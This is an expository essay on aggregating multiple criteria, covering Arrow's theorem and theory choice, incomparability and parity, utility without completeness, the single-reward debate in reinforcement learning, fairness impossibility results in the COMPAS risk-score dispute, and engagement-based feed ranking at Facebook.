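- X comes above Z. Only profit ranks X above Z, so profit has prevailed against both of the others.
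- X does not come above Z. Since Y is above Z, Y must be above X too. Only speed ranks Y above X, so speed has prevailed against both of the others.

If profit overrides the other two criteria on one pair of options, it decides every pair. Suppose the overall ranking puts X above Z, as profit does, although speed and satisfaction both put Z above X. By independence, it will do so whenever the criteria order X and Z this way. Now take a case where profit ranks the options X, Z, Y, and speed and satisfaction both put Z first. X comes above Z overall because the criteria order that pair as before, and Z comes above Y because all three criteria agree. X therefore comes above Y, however speed and satisfaction order those two. By independence again, X will come above Y whenever profit ranks it higher. The same reasoning extends to every other pair, so profit is a dictator.

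The proof assumed that profit and speed are decisive together. If they are not, applying the same reasoning to all three criteria shows that satisfaction is the dictator.

When one criterion is a dictator in Arrow's sense, the others can still break ties, as they do under strict priority. Okasha considers whether scientists could accept such a rule and always prefer the theory that best fits the data. He thinks this would be a mistake even for someone who cares most about data, because measurements contain random errors and a theory can fit those errors too closely.

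### Comparing sizes across criteria

The proof does not depend on how much more X earns than Z. The economist Amartya Sen, who thought this caused the impossibility, found that letting methods use numbers as well as rankings is not enough to remove it. Okasha explains that the impossibility remains if the method must give the same answer whenever someone rescales only one metric. To escape it, the managers need a way to compare a gain on one metric with a loss on another.

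Suppose that the forecasts behind the three rankings are these, with speed as the percentage of parcels that arrive the next day:

| Schedule | Weekly profit ($ thousands) | Speed | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 50 | 60 |
| Y | 80 | 90 | 50 |
| Z | 70 | 60 | 85 |

If the managers put a price on each point of speed and satisfaction, they can add up the totals and the circle disappears. But the winner depends on the prices:

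| Price of a point of speed | Price of a point of satisfaction | Total for X | Total for Y | Total for Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $200 | 122 | 108 | 99 |
| $1,000 | $1,000 | 210 | 220 | 215 |
| $1,000 | $2,000 | 270 | 270 | 300 |

All three price lists satisfy Arrow's conditions, restated for numbers, but each puts a different schedule first. Okasha draws a similar conclusion about science. The historian Thomas Kuhn had argued that scientists can agree on what makes a theory good and still choose different theories, because they give different weights to simplicity, accuracy and other virtues. Arrow's problem is that there are no acceptable methods of choosing, and Okasha thinks that Sen's way of avoiding it leads to Kuhn's problem, which is that there are too many.

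The firm could try to avoid setting prices by comparing percentages. Its managers can say that a schedule earns 20 per cent less and satisfies customers 40 per cent more without knowing what a point is worth in dollars. Okasha cites a proof by Tsui and Weymark that this limited comparison is enough to escape the impossibility, provided no metric can be negative. For example, the managers could multiply the three metrics, which gives 300,000 for X, 360,000 for Y and 357,000 for Z. Y stays first whatever units they use.

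Multiplying the metrics still involves a judgement about their importance, since it treats a 1 per cent gain in satisfaction as worth a 1 per cent gain in profit. A manager who cares more about customers could square the satisfaction score before multiplying, and Z would win easily. Percentage gains also make sense only on a scale with a meaningful zero, which profit has but a survey score may not.

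Okasha's best example of a justified combination is the Bayesian method of choosing between theories. It multiplies a theory's probability before the evidence by the probability of the evidence if the theory is true. Multiplying makes sense because both numbers help to determine how probable the theory is now. Profit and satisfaction help to answer a single question in this way only if the owners want both for the sake of the firm's long-run value. Otherwise, how much profit a point of satisfaction is worth is a value judgement.

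A comparison can also be definite but useless. If a firm owns 12 vans and the probability of rain tomorrow is 0.3, the first number is larger, and the comparison is definite because both quantities have fixed scales. But it doesn't help anyone decide whether to buy a van or an umbrella. Okasha makes the same point when he warns that "meaningful" has only a technical sense in this theory.

### Whether Arrow's conditions suit criteria

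Unlike voters, some criteria can rank the options in only one way. A voter might have preferred another candidate, but if one theory is simpler than another, it is hard to see how the order could have been reversed. The philosopher Susan Hurley raised this objection about moral values in the 1980s, arguing that a method should not have to handle rankings that could never occur. Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, likewise rejects this requirement, known as unrestricted domain, for choosing between theories, though he accepts that versions of the theorem with weaker conditions still limit the choice somewhat.

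Okasha (2015) concedes in his reply, *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, that he had overlooked this problem, but he points out that the impossibility often survives when only some combinations of rankings can occur. He did not know whether it survives with two criteria when one criterion's ranking is fixed and the other can rank the theories in any order. John Weymark gave him a partial answer. If neither criterion allows ties, some method meets the remaining conditions, but one criterion alone decides at least one pair among any three theories.

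The objection has less force for the delivery firm. A rise in fuel prices could reverse how two schedules rank on profit, and customers could change their minds about early deliveries. A firm that wants to choose its method before the forecasts come in has good reason to want one that handles many combinations.

Stegenga (2015), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, argues that scientists can rarely make the comparisons that Sen's escape needs. Statisticians can measure a model's simplicity by counting its adjustable numbers, but biologists in the 1940s had nothing to count when they debated whether genes were made of protein or DNA. Okasha agrees that the escape works only in some cases, but denies that two criteria must share a scale to be comparable. The delivery firm already has numbers and needs to know how much each should count, so better measurement would not help it much.

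Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, proposes grading each theory on each criterion, for example as "very good" or "fair", and choosing the theory with the higher median grade. When medians are equal, the method compares the grades on either side of the median. He shows that infinitely many methods based on grades satisfy his versions of Arrow's conditions, but only this one also meets a further requirement that limits how far a mistaken grade can affect the result.

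His example is an astronomer comparing Ptolemy's theory of the planets with Copernicus's around 1600:

| Theory | Accuracy | Consistency with accepted physics | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ptolemy | Good | Good | Fair |
| Copernicus | Good | Bad | Very good |

Ptolemy's and Copernicus's theories both have a median grade of "good", and Ptolemy's wins because its other grades are closer together. If simplicity counts double, Copernicus's wins. The method is unique only once someone has chosen the weights, so two astronomers who agree on every grade may still disagree about which theory is better.

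By calling Copernicus's simplicity "very good" and Ptolemy's consistency "good", the astronomer also compares two different virtues on one scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains that if judges may set very different thresholds for their grades, the grades carry no more information than rankings, and a result closely related to Arrow's applies again.

### Incomparability

Boyer-Kassem accepts that it may sometimes be better not to rank two theories, for instance when a teacher can cover both. The theories might excel in such different ways that the strengths of one don't make up for lacking the strengths of the other. If values can conflict like this, the managers may look for the right weights and fail because there are none.

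Joseph Raz argues in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that two options can be incomparable, meaning that neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. His example is a person who has good reasons to become a lawyer and good reasons to become a clarinettist, where reason may favour neither. The choice can still matter enormously. Raz also thinks that certain relationships partly consist in refusing some comparisons, so someone who would name a price for abandoning a friend does not fully understand friendship.

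The main argument for incomparability is known as the small-improvement argument. Imagine an owner of the delivery firm who values satisfied customers for their own sake. She compares schedule A, which earns $100,000 with a satisfaction score of 40, with schedule C, which earns $30,000 with a score of 90. Let A+ be the same as A but with an extra $100 a week. The argument has four premises:

1. A is not better than C, and C is not better than A.
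2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than C.
4. If A and C were equally good, anything better than A would be better than C.

If A and C were equally good, A+ would be better than C, by premises 2 and 4. This contradicts premise 3, so A and C are not equally good. Neither is better than the other, by premise 1, so none of the three usual relations (better, worse or equally good) holds between them.

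Premise 2 holds as long as the extra money has no hidden drawback. Premise 4 follows from what "equally good" normally means. If two parcels weigh the same, anything heavier than one is heavier than the other. The dispute is therefore mostly about premises 1 and 3.

One reply is that the owner is merely unsure. A may be slightly better than C even though she cannot tell, in which case premise 1 is false. The $100 might settle the matter even if she cannot see why it should. This reply is often right in business, where people disagree about forecasts and find it hard to imagine living with the results.

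Ruth Chang answers in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) with cases in which ignorance seems unlikely. A person who has just tasted a cup of coffee and a cup of tea may find neither tastier, and still not prefer a slightly better coffee to the tea. On Chang's view, the taster is not missing any fact about her own taste. But people can be wrong about their own preferences, so someone who believes there is always a fact about which option is better can reply that the taster is wrong about hers.

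John Broome offers another explanation in *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* (1997). "Better than" may be vague in the way "bald" is. If A's profit rises a dollar at a time, A will eventually be clearly better than C, but no single dollar seems to make the difference. Over some range of profits, it may be neither true nor false that A is better. Premises 1 and 3 are then not strictly true, because each says that one option is definitely not better than another.

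Broome doubts that vagueness and genuine incomparability can occur together. His argument concerns a version of A for which "this is better than C" is neither true nor false, while "C is better than this" is false. He argues that this version has the advantage over C and must therefore be better, so the case was not vague. Incomparability would then have to begin and end at an exact dollar amount, which he finds hard to believe. Other philosophers, including Erik Carlson, deny that a version with this kind of advantage must be better.

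Chang thinks hard choices feel different from borderline cases of vague words. If a man is borderline bald, people can decide to call him bald, and nothing is left to worry about. Someone who chose between two careers by deciding to call one "better" would have missed the problem. This is some evidence against Broome, but the difference in feeling could also come from how much is at stake.

Chang agrees with Raz that sometimes neither option is better and the two are not equally good, but she does not agree that this makes them incomparable. She thinks they can be "on a par", a fourth way of comparing them. She compares Mozart with Michelangelo for creativity, and imagines a very bad sculptor who is clearly less creative than Mozart. If we improve the sculptor in tiny steps until he is as creative as Michelangelo, no single step seems large enough to make him incomparable with Mozart. Chang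 concludes that Michelangelo must be comparable with Mozart too. This argument is open to doubt because reasoning by tiny steps often fails. For example, it would show that a man with no hair is not bald, since removing a single hair never seems to make someone bald.

### Without the completeness axiom

A single objective function is not enough on either Raz's or Chang's view. If A and C are incomparable or on a par, neither is at least as good as the other, which violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's completeness axiom. A single function f cannot represent this, because one of the numbers f(A) and f(C) is always at least as large as the other. Giving A and C the same number does not help, because any improvement to A would then rank it above C, even if the two were still incomparable or on a par.

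*Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004) drops completeness, keeps the other axioms in a suitable form, and shows that a set of utility functions can still represent the preferences. One lottery is at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility.

For example, suppose the owner thinks a point of satisfaction is worth between $1,200 and $1,600, and favours no price within that range. A leads by $148,000 to $138,000 at the lowest price, but C leads by $174,000 to $164,000 at the highest. She therefore has no overall preference between them, and an extra $100 for A doesn't change this. A would have to earn at least $10,000 more a week to do as well as C at every price in her range.

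She can still rule out B and D, because B is worse than both A and C at every price from $1,200 to $1,600, and B dominates D. She can pick either A or C, since neither is worse than any available alternative. Sen calls such an option "maximal" and reserves "optimal" for one that is at least as good as all the others, so by his definitions both schedules are maximal and neither is optimal.

Many people find this unsatisfactory because the owner has to choose a schedule. In a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, Phil Price argued that anyone who wants to pick the best option needs to put all the options on one preference scale. A commenter replied that someone can prefer one phone to each of three others even if her preferences among those three are circular. The owner can choose schedule A even if she can't compare it with C, though Price is right that she then can't call A the best.

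A more serious objection is that gaps in her preferences could cost her money. Suppose she has A+ and swaps it for C, since C is not worse. She then swaps C for A for the same reason, and ends up with $100 a week less than she started with. She can prevent this by never accepting an option that is worse than one she has given up. Her choice between A and C then depends on what she used to have, which some decision theorists consider irrational. That seems a minor drawback compared with inventing an exchange rate she does not believe in.

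### The dispute over a single reward

Reinforcement learning researchers also dispute whether one number, the reward, is enough. In *Reward Is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton propose that maximising reward in a rich environment could produce all the abilities associated with intelligence. A squirrel that seeks only food still has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and deal with rival squirrels. The proposal is mainly about what a program could learn from a single reward. Maximising that reward could make the program very capable even if the reward left out much of what people want.

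In *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough*, Vamplew and colleagues (2022) reply that programs should receive a separate reward for each objective, rather than a single number (a scalar). A program that has tracked profit and satisfaction separately can adapt when the owners change their priorities, whereas one trained on a fixed total may have to learn again. They also argue that relying on a single reward creates unacceptable risks of unsafe or unethical behaviour. However, a program with separate rewards still needs priorities to choose between A and C.

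Kloumann and Tygert go further and consider it impossible, unnecessary and undesirable to reduce everyone's values to one reward. In one of their examples, from statistics, someone has to estimate three or more unrelated averages and wants the smallest expected total of squared errors. A result by James and Stein implies that she should let each estimate depend on data about the others. Kloumann and Tygert find this bizarre and blame the use of a single total. But the method does lower the expected total, which is what she wanted, so the example is a warning only to people who care about each estimate separately.

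*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), by Bowling, Martin, Abel and Dabney, makes the dispute more precise. The hypothesis, which is associated with Sutton, is that all goals can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single reward over time. Bowling and colleagues prove that a person's preferences over possible histories fit this description exactly when they satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and one further condition about time. The value u of a history can then be written as

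u(t, h) = r(t) + γu(h)

Here t is the first step, h is everything that follows, r(t) is the reward for the first step, and γ, which may depend on t, is a discount on what comes later. The further condition is that putting the same step before any two possible futures multiplies the difference in their values by γ.

Ordinary goals can break these conditions. Suppose the firm wants its only van to serve both the north and the south of a city. After a trip to either district, a trip to the other is the better continuation. No discount can reverse the ranking in this way. A designer can often fix this by letting the program observe which districts the van has already served, so that the reward for a trip can depend on that history.

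Limits on risk are harder to repair. Suppose a delivery firm wants as much profit as possible but accepts at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident. It rejects a lucrative route with a 2 in 1,000 chance in favour of a safer one. But if the firm will send the van out only if a coin lands heads, the lucrative route's overall risk falls to 1 in 1,000, so the firm prefers it. This reversal breaks the independence axiom, and no single reward can produce it. Skalse and Abate (2023) found that a single reward that depends only on the current step cannot express most goals in any of three classes: those that combine several objectives, those that involve attitudes to risk, and those that depend on what could have happened.

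Bowling and colleagues' result also covers incomparability, because completeness is one of their axioms. If the owner regards A and C as incomparable, no single reward can represent her preferences. A programmer who needs one anyway could price a point of satisfaction at $1,300, which makes A better, or at $1,500, which makes C better. Both prices are within the range she accepts, but either one would make the program consistently favour a schedule that she never preferred.

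## Fairness measures that cannot all be satisfied

The delivery firm might still find a fifth schedule with higher profits and happier customers than any of the first four. But some measures are mathematically impossible to satisfy together, so no new option can resolve the conflict. The best-known example comes from American courts, where judges use risk scores to help decide whom to release before trial.

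### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. Its developer, formerly Northpointe, now trades as equivant. The tool uses answers to questions about such things as past arrests, friends' criminal behaviour, work and housing, but not about race.

In 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica accused the tool of bias against Black defendants in *Machine Bias*. Its reporters had obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked whether the police arrested them again within two years. They treated any score of 5 or more as a flag for higher risk. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts behind these figures:

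| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Share flagged among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Share not flagged among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Share who reoffended among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica objected that COMPAS's errors differed by race. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged Black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white defendants. It had also missed white reoffenders much more often than Black ones.

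In its *Response to ProPublica*, the company equivant "unequivocally rejects" the charge. Its defence relied on the last row of the table, which shows that flagged defendants reoffended at similar rates whatever their race. A judge could therefore draw about the same conclusion from a flag on a Black defendant as from one on a white defendant. An earlier company study had also found that COMPAS ranked defendants about equally well within each race. When a defendant who reoffended was compared with one of the same race who didn't, the reoffender had the higher score 69 per cent of the time among white defendants and 67 per cent among Black defendants.

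ProPublica replied that this might satisfy judges, the tool's main users, but looks very different to a defendant whom the tool wrongly flags.

### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides' figures follow from one equation. It relates four quantities, each measured within a single group:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
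- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag.

In a group of N people, Np reoffend, and the tool correctly flags Np(1 − FNR) of them. The ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is (1 − PPV)/PPV, so the number of wrong flags is

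Np(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing this by N(1 − p), the number of people who do not reoffend, gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value and false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. The equation doesn't depend on how the tool works, so it also applies to a judge's own guesses.

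Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50 per cent and 30 per cent. In group 1, 500 people reoffend and the tool flags 300 of them. Those 300 are 60 per cent of everyone it flags, so it must also flag 200 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 40 per cent. In group 2, 300 people reoffend and the tool flags 180 of them, along with 120 of the 700 who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 17 per cent.

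The tool's designers could make a different pair of measures equal across the two groups, but the third would then differ. In this table, the first figure in each cell is for group 1 and the second for group 2.

| Measures made equal | FPR | FNR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV and FNR | 40%, 17% | 40%, 40% | 60%, 60% |
| PPV and FPR | 17%, 17% | 74%, 40% | 60%, 60% |
| FPR and FNR | 40%, 40% | 40%, 40% | 60%, 39% |

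Moving from the first row to the second spares about 114 people in group 1 from a wrong flag, but the tool then misses about 171 more reoffenders. The third row makes the error rates equal by wrongly flagging another 160 people in group 2, without making anyone in group 1 better off. Anyone who cares only about reducing errors will consider it worse than the first row.

Chouldechova's identity explains most of the gap that ProPublica found. If COMPAS had had its overall PPV of 61 per cent and overall FNR of 37 per cent for both races, its false positive rates would still have been about 42 per cent for Black defendants and 26 per cent for white defendants.

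*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that a processing mistake had raised the overall reoffending rate in the data from 36 to 45 per cent. The mistake hardly affected the error rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. But by the identity, if the error rates stay the same and the base rate falls to 36 per cent, the PPV must also fall, from 61 to about 52 per cent. A COMPAS flag was therefore weaker evidence than either side had thought.

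How much a gap in false positive rates matters depends on what courts do with the flag. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives a longer penalty to everyone whom the tool flags. If the penalty were ten months longer, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two months more on average than white defendants who would not, because their chance of being flagged is 21 percentage points higher. But if a flag led to help, such as drug treatment, the same gap would favour Black defendants who would not reoffend, a possibility raised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*.

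### A theorem about risk scores

A similar conflict arises when a tool reports probabilities instead of flags. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of, say, 0.3, 30 per cent reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the positive class: reoffenders have the same average score in both groups.
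- Balance for the negative class: non-reoffenders have the same average score in both groups.

They proved that no method of scoring can meet all three unless the groups have equal base rates or the method predicts perfectly.

We can see why from the averages. Let x be the average score of reoffenders and y the average score of non-reoffenders. Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. Calibration requires each group's average score to equal its base rate. For groups with base rates p₁ and p₂, this means

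p₁ = xp₁ + y(1 − p₁)

p₂ = xp₂ + y(1 − p₂)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

p₁ − p₂ = (x − y)(p₁ − p₂)

So either p₁ = p₂ or x − y = 1. Since scores run from 0 to 1, x − y can equal 1 only if every reoffender scores 1 and everyone else scores 0, which is perfect prediction.

When base rates are equal, a court could meet all three conditions by giving everyone the same score, but that score would not help a judge decide whom to release. More informative scores may or may not meet the conditions.

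Slightly relaxing the conditions doesn't fully remove the conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a method can come arbitrarily close to meeting all three only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

### Ranking kinds of fairness

Many people conclude that a society has to decide which kind of fairness matters most. Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend a ranking of these kinds, but they point out that critics can always find a natural reason to call a set of scores biased, except in the two special cases.

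The principle of treating like cases alike doesn't settle the ranking, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, both sides in the COMPAS dispute can appeal to it. ProPublica can say that two people who will behave the same way should have the same chance of being flagged, while Northpointe can say that two people with the same score should be equally likely to reoffend.

Loi, Herlitz and Heidari clarify the disagreement by proposing that a decision rule is unfair if people who are equal in whatever justifies unequal treatment have unequal prospects under it. Anyone applying this principle to bail has to say what justifies detaining someone, which people disagreed about long before there were risk scores. If the justification is what the person will actually do, unequal false positive rates look unfair, because people who will not reoffend face different chances of detention. If the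 justification is the risk that a judge can reasonably see at the time, unequal rates may not be unfair.

A court might ignore the ranking and weigh how bad each kind of error is. Chouldechova cites estimates that failing to flag a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as wrongly flagging someone. At 2.6, a court should flag anyone whose chance of reoffending is above about 28 per cent, but at 15 it should flag anyone above about 6 per cent. Even if everyone agreed on the ratio, using one cutoff for all defendants would usually lead to unequal error rates, because the groups have different numbers of people just above and below it.

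Requiring equal error rates has drawbacks too. In a talk announced in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, the researcher Sharad Goel planned to argue that it can harm the groups it is meant to protect. In the example with two groups of 1,000, suppose reoffenders in group 1 mostly harm others in that group. Equalising the false positive rates at 17 per cent would wrongly flag 114 fewer members of group 1 but expose the group to 171 more unflagged reoffenders. Goel also thought that calibration, though generally desirable, did little to guarantee fair decisions.

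### Hedden's coins

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that fairness does not require all these measures. If a perfectly fair method of prediction can violate a measure, then fairness does not require it.

In his example, everyone receives a coin at random and then goes at random into room A or room B. Each coin has a label giving its true chance of landing heads. To predict how someone's coin will land, the predictor reads the label and says "heads" if the chance is above one half. Nobody could predict any better, and the rooms play no part in the prediction. Suppose that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels would lead one to expect:

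| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| People whose coins land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| FPR | 30% | 40% |
| FNR | 10% | 40% |
| PPV | 75% | 60% |

The base rates are equal, so neither Chouldechova's identity nor the theorem forces these differences. They arise because room A has more clear cases, which are easier to predict. Hedden considers eleven proposed measures, and his fair method violates all of them except calibration within groups.

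The argument counts against Northpointe as well as ProPublica, because equal PPV is among the ten measures that fail. But Chouldechova and earlier researchers found COMPAS roughly calibrated by race, so on Hedden's view COMPAS passes the one test that remains.

If Hedden is right, the theorem doesn't show that fair prediction is impossible, since a designer can satisfy calibration and ignore the balance conditions. But he accepts that unequal error rates may be evidence of something unfair, such as the use of a stand-in for race. He also accepts that a fair tool can do harm in an unjust society, which may be a good reason to modify it or stop using it. He would often prefer to change something else, such as how judges use the scores or the social conditions behind the base rates. A court that agrees with him about fairness still has to decide how many people it is willing to detain wrongly.

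### Replies to Hedden

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, object that the label on a coin is a fact about that coin alone, which anyone can establish by tossing it many times. A court cannot run repeated trials on a defendant, so COMPAS has to rely on what happened to other people. They argue that judging someone by other people's behaviour needs a special justification, because people have some claim to be treated as individuals. Fairness might therefore require equal error rates for COMPAS even if it doesn't for the coins.

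Viganò and colleagues are right that one example about coins cannot settle what fairness requires in every kind of prediction. But Hedden also considers a version in which a tool predicts real behaviour, such as loan defaults, from people's real characteristics, and only the assignment to rooms is random. Such a tool could be trained on other people's records. As long as each score matches the person's true probability, it is still hard to see how the scores are unfair to anyone because of their room. To answer this version, Viganò and colleagues would have to rely on the fact that real tools can seldom determine anyone's true probability.

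A different objection is that race is not like being in room A. Hedden grants that nobody has been oppressed for being in a room and that rooms don't affect how coins land. Lazar and Stone's view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia describes it, depends on this difference. They hold that a tool is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its designers could improve it for that group without making it unreasonably worse for others. The coin example doesn't refute this view, since neither room is disadvantaged and nobody can improve on the labels. The view also avoids the waste in the third row of the earlier table, because it requires better predictions for the disadvantaged group, not equal errors whatever the consequences.

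Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, criticises calibration, the measure that Hedden keeps. Calibration is appealing because a calibrated score "means the same thing" for everyone, but each person belongs to many groups, and a score that is calibrated by race may not be calibrated by sex or age. For example, ProPublica found that among people COMPAS rated high risk, 61 per cent of men reoffended but only 48 per cent of women. That rating would have misled a judge about a white woman's risk, however well the scores were calibrated by race.

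Only a perfect predictor could be calibrated for every possible group, so requiring this is not a solution. For any imperfect tool, one can define a group consisting only of the people it gets wrong. A designer can reasonably reply that race and sex matter more than most other groupings. But that is a judgement about history and society, and it is hard to combine with a defence of calibration that relies on an example where the groups are people in two arbitrary rooms.

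The philosopher Benjamin Eva proposes replacing calibration with base rate tracking, which requires the difference between two groups' average scores to match the difference between their base rates. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) shows that base rate tracking is weaker than calibration but still conflicts with equal error rates. The proof above shows why, at least for average scores, because its last line uses only the difference between the groups' averages, and base rate tracking fixes that difference at the same value as calibration does.

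### How large the conflict is in practice

The size of the conflict depends on the base rates and on how good the predictions are. If the tool in the earlier example had a PPV of 0.9 and an FNR of 0.1 in both groups, the false positive rates would be 10 and 4 per cent instead of 40 and 17. The first rate would still be more than twice the second, but the difference would harm far fewer people.

People who can accept small differences between groups have more models to choose from. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, tested this on five real data sets and found many models with nearly equal false positive rates, false negative rates and positive predictive values across groups, even when the base rates differed moderately.

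Chouldechova's identity allows something similar for COMPAS. With base rates of 51 and 39 per cent, Black and white defendants could have PPVs of 64 and 58 per cent, false negative rates of 40 and 34 per cent, and false positive rates of 35 and 31 per cent. No gap is larger than 6 points, whereas ProPublica found one of 21 points. These figures are arithmetically possible, but COMPAS might not be able to achieve them. Even if it could, courts would probably need a higher cutoff for Black defendants than for white defendants, and Hedden notes that using different cutoffs might itself be unfair.

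Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021) examined a different trade-off, between fairness and accuracy, in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness–accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*. They studied education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety programmes that had limited places. When they adjusted each group's cutoff so that the programmes would reach the same share of people in need in every group, accuracy hardly fell. But they equalised only one kind of error, so the groups may still have differed on other fairness measures.

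### Choosing what to predict

All these measures compare a prediction with a recorded outcome, which somebody has to choose first. COMPAS's developers wanted to predict crime, but ProPublica could check only whether the police had made a new arrest. Suppose that 60 per cent of people in each of two groups commit another crime, and the police catch five in six of these reoffenders in one group but only half in the other. The recorded base rates will be 50 and 30 per cent, as in the earlier example, although both groups reoffend at the same rate. A tool could be perfectly calibrated for arrests and still wrongly rate one group as more dangerous. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions arrests for violent crime as an alternative, because researchers think policing practices distort them less.

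It is easier to see how much this choice can matter in health records, which contain more than one outcome. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer and colleagues used such records to study the algorithm mentioned earlier, which predicted patients' costs instead of their health needs. The algorithm did not use race. Hospitals used its scores to choose patients for a programme of extra help, and those in the top 3 per cent qualified automatically.

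The researchers compared the scores of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at a large teaching hospital with the patients' later costs and their medical records. The scores predicted cost about equally accurately for both races, but they badly understated how ill Black patients were relative to white patients. Among patients at the cutoff for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of conditions.

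To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those who automatically qualified from 18 to 47 per cent. The researchers also trained new algorithms on the same kind of data to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14 per cent of those in the top 3 per cent when the algorithm predicted cost, and 27 per cent when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

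The scores were roughly calibrated for cost but not for illness, so they pass Hedden's test when checked against cost and fail it when checked against illness.

Counting chronic conditions is also a choice. A simple count gives mild asthma and heart failure equal weight, and the sickest patients may not benefit most from extra help. A hospital that wants the programme to improve health as much as possible would have to predict how much each patient would gain from it, which is harder to measure than either cost or illness.

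## AI systems given an engagement target

Cost was convenient for the hospital algorithm to predict because hospitals record it for every patient. Social media companies have even fuller records of engagement, which is measured use of a service, such as clicks, replies, viewing time and return visits. They use these records to decide which posts each person sees. Some chatbot developers now train their models partly on user ratings. A company can treat engagement as a proxy for what users want or as its own goal.

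### From predicted clicks to an ordered feed

*Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* estimates that people on X write about 400 million posts a day, while each user reads a few hundred at most. A social network's software removes clearly illegal material, selects candidate posts for each user and then ranks them. The software can't use a goal as vague as "keep people entertained" to decide which of two posts to put first, so engineers replace it with something they can calculate.

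For each candidate post, a machine-learning model estimates the probability that this user will like it, comment on it, share it and so on. The ranker multiplies each probability p by a weight w and adds up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The post with the highest score goes to the top. The company can check the predicted probabilities against what users actually do. The weights set how much each kind of engagement counts relative to the others, and no record of past clicks can establish that a comment is worth thirty likes.

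### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would change its News Feed to encourage "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, between friends and family. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) uses internal documents to describe the point system behind the change. A like earned 1 point. A reaction, such as a heart or an angry face, earned 5, and so did a reshare without text. A significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Facebook also multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

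Suppose that a ranker uses these points as weights, without the multipliers, and has to order three posts:

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reaction | Chance of a significant comment | Score if every weight is 1 | Score with weights of 1, 5 and 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A publisher's recipe video | 30% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| A friend's holiday photo | 20% | 4% | 1% | 0.25 | 0.70 |
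| An attack on a politician | 5% | 6% | 3% | 0.14 | 1.25 |

The weights reverse the order, putting the friend's photo above the publisher's video, as Zuckerberg intended, but also putting the attack above both. The formula scores a delighted friend's comment the same as a furious stranger's unless the multipliers distinguish them.

Zuckerberg said that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others, and that he expected time on Facebook to fall. The company was also responding to a decline in comments, likes and reshares in late 2017, as Metz explains in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. Hagey and Horwitz report that staff feared users might eventually leave altogether.

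The change worked by the company's own measures. In tests in August 2018, people spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the fall in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. According to one memo, users also trusted posts from close connections more and found them more meaningful. But when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users that summer, many felt that their feeds had got worse.

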